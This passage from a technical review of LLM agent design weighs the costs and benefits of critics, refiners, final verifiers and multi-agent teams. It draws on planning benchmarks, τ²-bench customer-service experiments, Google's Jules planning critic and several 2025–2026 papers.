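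| Design | Calls | Tokens read and written | Price (US cents) | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor only | 1 | 2,000 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Actor and critic, flag is no | 2 | 4,500 | 1.9 | 20 |
| Actor, critic and refiner | 3 | 7,500 | 3.0 | 30 |
| Actor, then three rounds of critique and revision | 7 | 24,500 | 8.8 | 70 |

Three calls use 3.75 times as many tokens as one, and seven calls use about 12 times as many. Keeping only the latest plan and critique can save tokens, but the loop may then repeat a mistake identified in an earlier critique.

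If the refinement flag is yes in 30% of rounds, the average is 4,500 + 0.3 × 3,000 = 5,400 tokens per round, 28% fewer than if the refiner always ran. Running three separate actor calls in parallel would add 4,000 tokens but almost no delay.

The extra tokens and time add up when an agent plans often. Over a million steps of Crafter, 10,000 rounds of planning would produce up to 5 million tokens of replies with the actor alone and 10 to 15 million with the full pipeline. For a single weekend trip, a few cents and 20 extra seconds matter little compared with booking the wrong €180 flight.

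### A test against hidden rules

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (October 2026) measured success and cost on 50 tasks, ten of which were impossible. The tasks came from five domains, including Blocksworld, package delivery, and two new ones about computer servers and hospital beds. The models read each task in ordinary English, and a validator checked every action against a formal description the models couldn't see.

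Four models attempted every task in two settings. In the first, the model wrote a whole plan or declared the task impossible, using one of six prompting methods. In the second, it acted step by step through tools, using one of three agent designs. It could inspect the current state at any time, but a single action with an unmet precondition ended the attempt. For seven of the nine methods, the table gives the average tokens per attempt and the percentage of the 40 solvable tasks that each model completed.

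| Method | Tokens (thousands) | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan: one call | 1.5 | 12.5 | 57.5 | 25.0 | 45.0 |
| Whole plan: written reasoning first | 4.3 | 27.5 | 77.5 | 22.5 | 62.5 |
| Whole plan: Self-Refine | 7.1 | 7.5 | 57.5 | 22.5 | 50.0 |
| Whole plan: Tree of Thoughts | 32.3 | 17.5 | 42.5 | 15.0 | 35.0 |
| Step by step: ReAct | 25.6 | 7.5 | 40.0 | 12.5 | 32.5 |
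| Step by step: Reflexion | 28.7 | 7.5 | 35.0 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| Step by step: ReAct with a critic | 45.1 | 0.0 | 35.0 | 10.0 | 32.5 |

Self-Refine used almost five times as many tokens as a single call, and the average success rate stayed at about 35%. Asking the model to reason in writing before it planned raised the average to 47.5% and used fewer tokens than Self-Refine.

The critique in this version of Self-Refine could report only formal faults, such as unknown names, inputs in the wrong order or bad formatting. Only 1.3% of the outputs were malformed, whereas 46–64% of the plans, depending on the method, included an action whose preconditions did not hold. The critique therefore had almost nothing to correct, so the result is weak evidence about critics that check preconditions.

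The critic in the step-by-step setting did judge whether actions were valid. Before each action that would change the state, and before the agent declared the task finished, a separate call to the same model approved or rejected the proposal. If it rejected the proposal, the agent received the reason and tried again. Unmet preconditions still ended 66% of attempts on solvable tasks, compared with 67% for plain ReAct. The agent also ran out of turns in 15.0% of attempts, compared with 0.6% without the critic, because every rejected proposal used up a turn.

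This critic read the same history as the agent but could not inspect the state. The agent inspected the state before only 6.7% of its actions, so the critic often had no current information about it. The critic was prompted to judge whether the move was safe and valid but, unlike the critic used by Bohnet and colleagues, was not told to list the preconditions and check each one. The paper recommends a validator that blocks impossible actions before they are executed, but it did not test whether agents would recover after being blocked.

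No method was good at recognising impossible tasks. The models identified them in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%), and the agents with a critic never did. The models wrongly called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts.

Every model did worse when acting step by step than when planning in one call. The paper proves this was avoidable, since an agent could have read the task, written a whole plan and carried it out within its turn limit. The result supports planning ahead when the rules are known and nothing changes unexpectedly.

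The study is too small to rule out a modest benefit from critics. With 40 solvable tasks and one run per configuration, a difference had to reach about 25 points to pass the paper's statistical test. None did, including GPT-4o's 20-point gain from written reasoning. The researchers also chose models that don't reason at length before answering, all from the GPT-4o generation, so the success rates are a poor guide to late-2026 models.

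### Better plans or fewer wrong acceptances

A critic can be worth adding even when it doesn't raise the success rate, if it stops the system from accepting bad results. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen measured these two benefits separately in September 2026, using customer-service tasks from τ²-bench such as exchanging an item or cancelling an order.

In the main experiment, the agent received either a plan written in advance for the task or an equally long list of shuffled words from the shop's policy. The shuffled text controlled for the effect of a longer prompt. Across 265 matched pairs of runs, the plans raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points (90% confidence interval 1.15 to 13.36). The gain was 13.0 points on the more complex tasks and 2.1 on the simpler ones.

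With the plans, DeepSeek Flash and Qwen Turbo each gained about 13 points, while Kimi did slightly worse. Leaving out either DeepSeek or Qwen widened the interval to include zero. People wrote the plans by hand, and the records don't show what information they had, so the plans may have been better than an actor could write. The experiment shows how much a good plan may help an agent, but it didn't test whether a pipeline can produce one.

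The second component was a final verifier, which decided after the task had ended whether to accept the agent's work. It used the same model that had done the task, read at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and could not consult the shop's database. Even so, it rejected 83 of 137 invalid results (61%) and only 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). Wrong acceptances fell from 57.2% to 21.0% of runs, and the verifier cost less than one cent per run. On a smaller set of airline tasks, it also rejected 61% of invalid results, but it rejected 7 of 17 correct ones (41%).

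To compare the two components, Zhang and colleagues calculate

value = V · (rise in success rate) + L · (fall in wrong acceptances) − extra cost

where V is the value of a success and L is the loss from a wrong acceptance. The table gives the average value per task, compared with an agent that has neither component, on tasks that change an order or account. It averages over V = $1, $5 and $20.

| What the designer adds | L = $2 | L = $200 |
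|---|---|---|
| Prewritten plan | $1.97 | $35.13 |
| Final verifier | $1.53 | $97.31 |
| Both, plus repair, memory and control of tool use | $0.55 | $99.20 |

The plan completes more tasks than the verifier, but the verifier prevents more wrong acceptances (about 48 per 100 tasks, compared with about 17). The plan is therefore worth more when mistakes are cheap, and the figures in the table imply that the verifier is worth more once L exceeds about $3.40. Using all the components prevented only slightly more wrong acceptances than using the verifier alone, and added 12 times as much to the running cost.

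The calculation attributes a small rise in success to the verifier, which could not have caused it because it ran after the work was done. Without that rise, the crossover moves to about $5.20. More seriously, the formula omits the loss from withholding a correct result. If a withheld result loses its full value, and we ignore the verifier's small running cost, the verifier was worthwhile in the retail tests only when the loss from a wrong acceptance (L) was at least 19% of the value of a success (V), since this requires 83L > 16V.

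That threshold rises as the agent improves. With the same error rates and an agent that is right 90% of the time, the verifier would stop about 6 wrong results per 100 tasks and withhold about 16 correct ones. The verifier would then be worthwhile only if the harm from accepting a wrong result were more than 2.6 times the value of a success.

A final check also comes too late to undo a refund or a ticket purchase, whereas a plan critic can flag the mistake before the agent acts. The closest equivalent to a critic and refiner in this study, an evaluator with a repair procedure, showed no clear benefit. The agent with this addition succeeded on 36.2% of tasks, compared with 37.9% for the basic agent, and the average cost nearly doubled, from 1.4 to 2.7 cents.

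### Google's Planning Critic

In January 2026, Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* announced an agent that critiques and refines plans before Jules, Google's coding agent, starts writing code. It reviews only the plans that go ahead without a person's approval. Jules already had a critic for finished code changes, described in Google's *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally*.

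Google reports that this cut task failure rates by 9.5% and added "a small amount of time" to planning. The announcement doesn't give the original failure rate, the number or type of tasks, the method of comparison or the length of the delay. A failure rate of 20% would fall to 18.1% if the 9.5% is a relative reduction, or to 10.5% if it means percentage points.

The figure is useful because it comes from a commercial product and concerns only the review of plans, whereas GitHub's results for Rubber Duck combined reviews of plans, code and tests. But it doesn't separate the effect of critique from that of refinement, and Google doesn't say how Jules would have performed if it had spent the same extra time planning without a critic.

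### Comparisons at equal compute

A three-call pipeline may beat one call only because it uses more computation. *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026) tested this explanation in a system that improves reinforcement-learning policies. One call proposes a policy, and a second revises it after reading a record of what the policy did. The system then keeps whichever version scores better.

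Making extra proposals, running the first stage twice without the record, and asking for a draft, critique and revision in one call were simpler or needed less compute, but none matched the full method. Always accepting the revision also did worse. The second call helped because it had new evidence and the system could discard a bad revision. SGA-ACR's refiner has neither advantage, because it acts before the plan has been tried and nothing compares its plan with the original.

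*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, December 2025) makes a much broader comparison, testing nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, alone and in teams. It aims to give teams and single agents the same tools, prompts and total computation. The table gives average success rates for teams in which a coordinator divides the work and checks the results, and for teams in which the agents debate.

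| Benchmark | One agent (%) | Coordinator and helpers (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Finance Agent | 34.9 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| PlanCraft (making Minecraft items) | 56.8 | 28.2 | 33.2 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 |

Teams did best on financial analysis, where agents could study news, company filings and operations separately. They did worst on PlanCraft, the benchmark closest to Crafter, where every team design lowered the success rate by 39–70%. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients and made the item, while a team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents and used much of its budget on messages.

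From these results, Kim and colleagues derive a rule that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This resembles the break-even point for revision, but 45% is only a rough guide. Debate helped on Workbench, where one agent already scored 62.9%, and a coordinator lowered the score on a set of command-line tasks where one agent scored only 34.4%. The statistical evidence for the rule also weakens when the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks.

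It is also unclear how closely the computation was matched. The paper describes total reasoning tokens as matched, but reports that a single agent achieved about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as a team with a coordinator, even though their overall success rates were almost the same. Both statements can be true only if they are based on different token counts. The teams also divided the work, whereas a planning critic reads the whole plan, so the PlanCraft losses are a reason to worry about coordination overhead but do not directly test actor-critic-refiner pipelines.

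### Reasoning models that check their own work

Reasoning models can draft, check and correct an answer within a single call, which may leave less for a separate critic to do. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, April 2026) compared a single call with several teams of agents, giving each the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The teams included two debating agents that criticised each other's answers, and a group of specialists with a sceptic that looked for pitfalls. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

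The questions required combining several facts. With only 100 thinking tokens, too few for useful reasoning, debate averaged 37.0% and a single call 29.0%. With 500 tokens, the single call averaged 39.0%, debate 38.0% and the group with the sceptic 36.5%. Tran and Kiela report that a single call was the best design, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget above the smallest.

Their explanation comes from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything available to a single model, and M the messages that one agent writes from C for the next. Then

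I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much information one quantity gives about another. A summary of hotel listings, for example, cannot reveal more about the cheapest room than the listings themselves. The inequality applies to a stage that receives only messages. A critic that also gets the full listings loses nothing, and one that looks up new opening hours has information that was never in C.

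The inequality also describes what an ideal reader could learn, but real models overlook details in long or cluttered prompts. Tran and Kiela therefore expect teams to become competitive when a single model uses its context poorly. They also found that in single calls the Gemini models often stopped reasoning well before reaching the budget, whereas teams produced more visible reasoning under the same limit. Prompting the model to list ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering, all in one call, mostly helped the Gemini models, so a designer could try that before adding a critic.

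The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) reports that even advanced reasoning models often struggle to tell whether their own attempts are correct when they have no reference answer. The developers therefore trained their model to check its attempts whenever its progress stalled, which also improved its solutions.

*Guided Verifier* (2026) found a similar gap on questions that combine text and images. Training improved a model's reasoning more than its ability to check answers. On every benchmark tested, a model trained as a verifier gave better results than the reasoning model checking itself.

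A critic doesn't always have to be a stronger model than the actor, though. In the ProCeedRL experiments, Gao and colleagues tried Qwen3-8B, a larger Qwen3 reasoning model and DeepSeek-V3 as critic and refiner. All three helped, and Qwen3-8B improved substantially even when it criticised its own steps. Those critics saw each step's result in the environment before judging it, so they had evidence that a critic reading an untried plan would lack.
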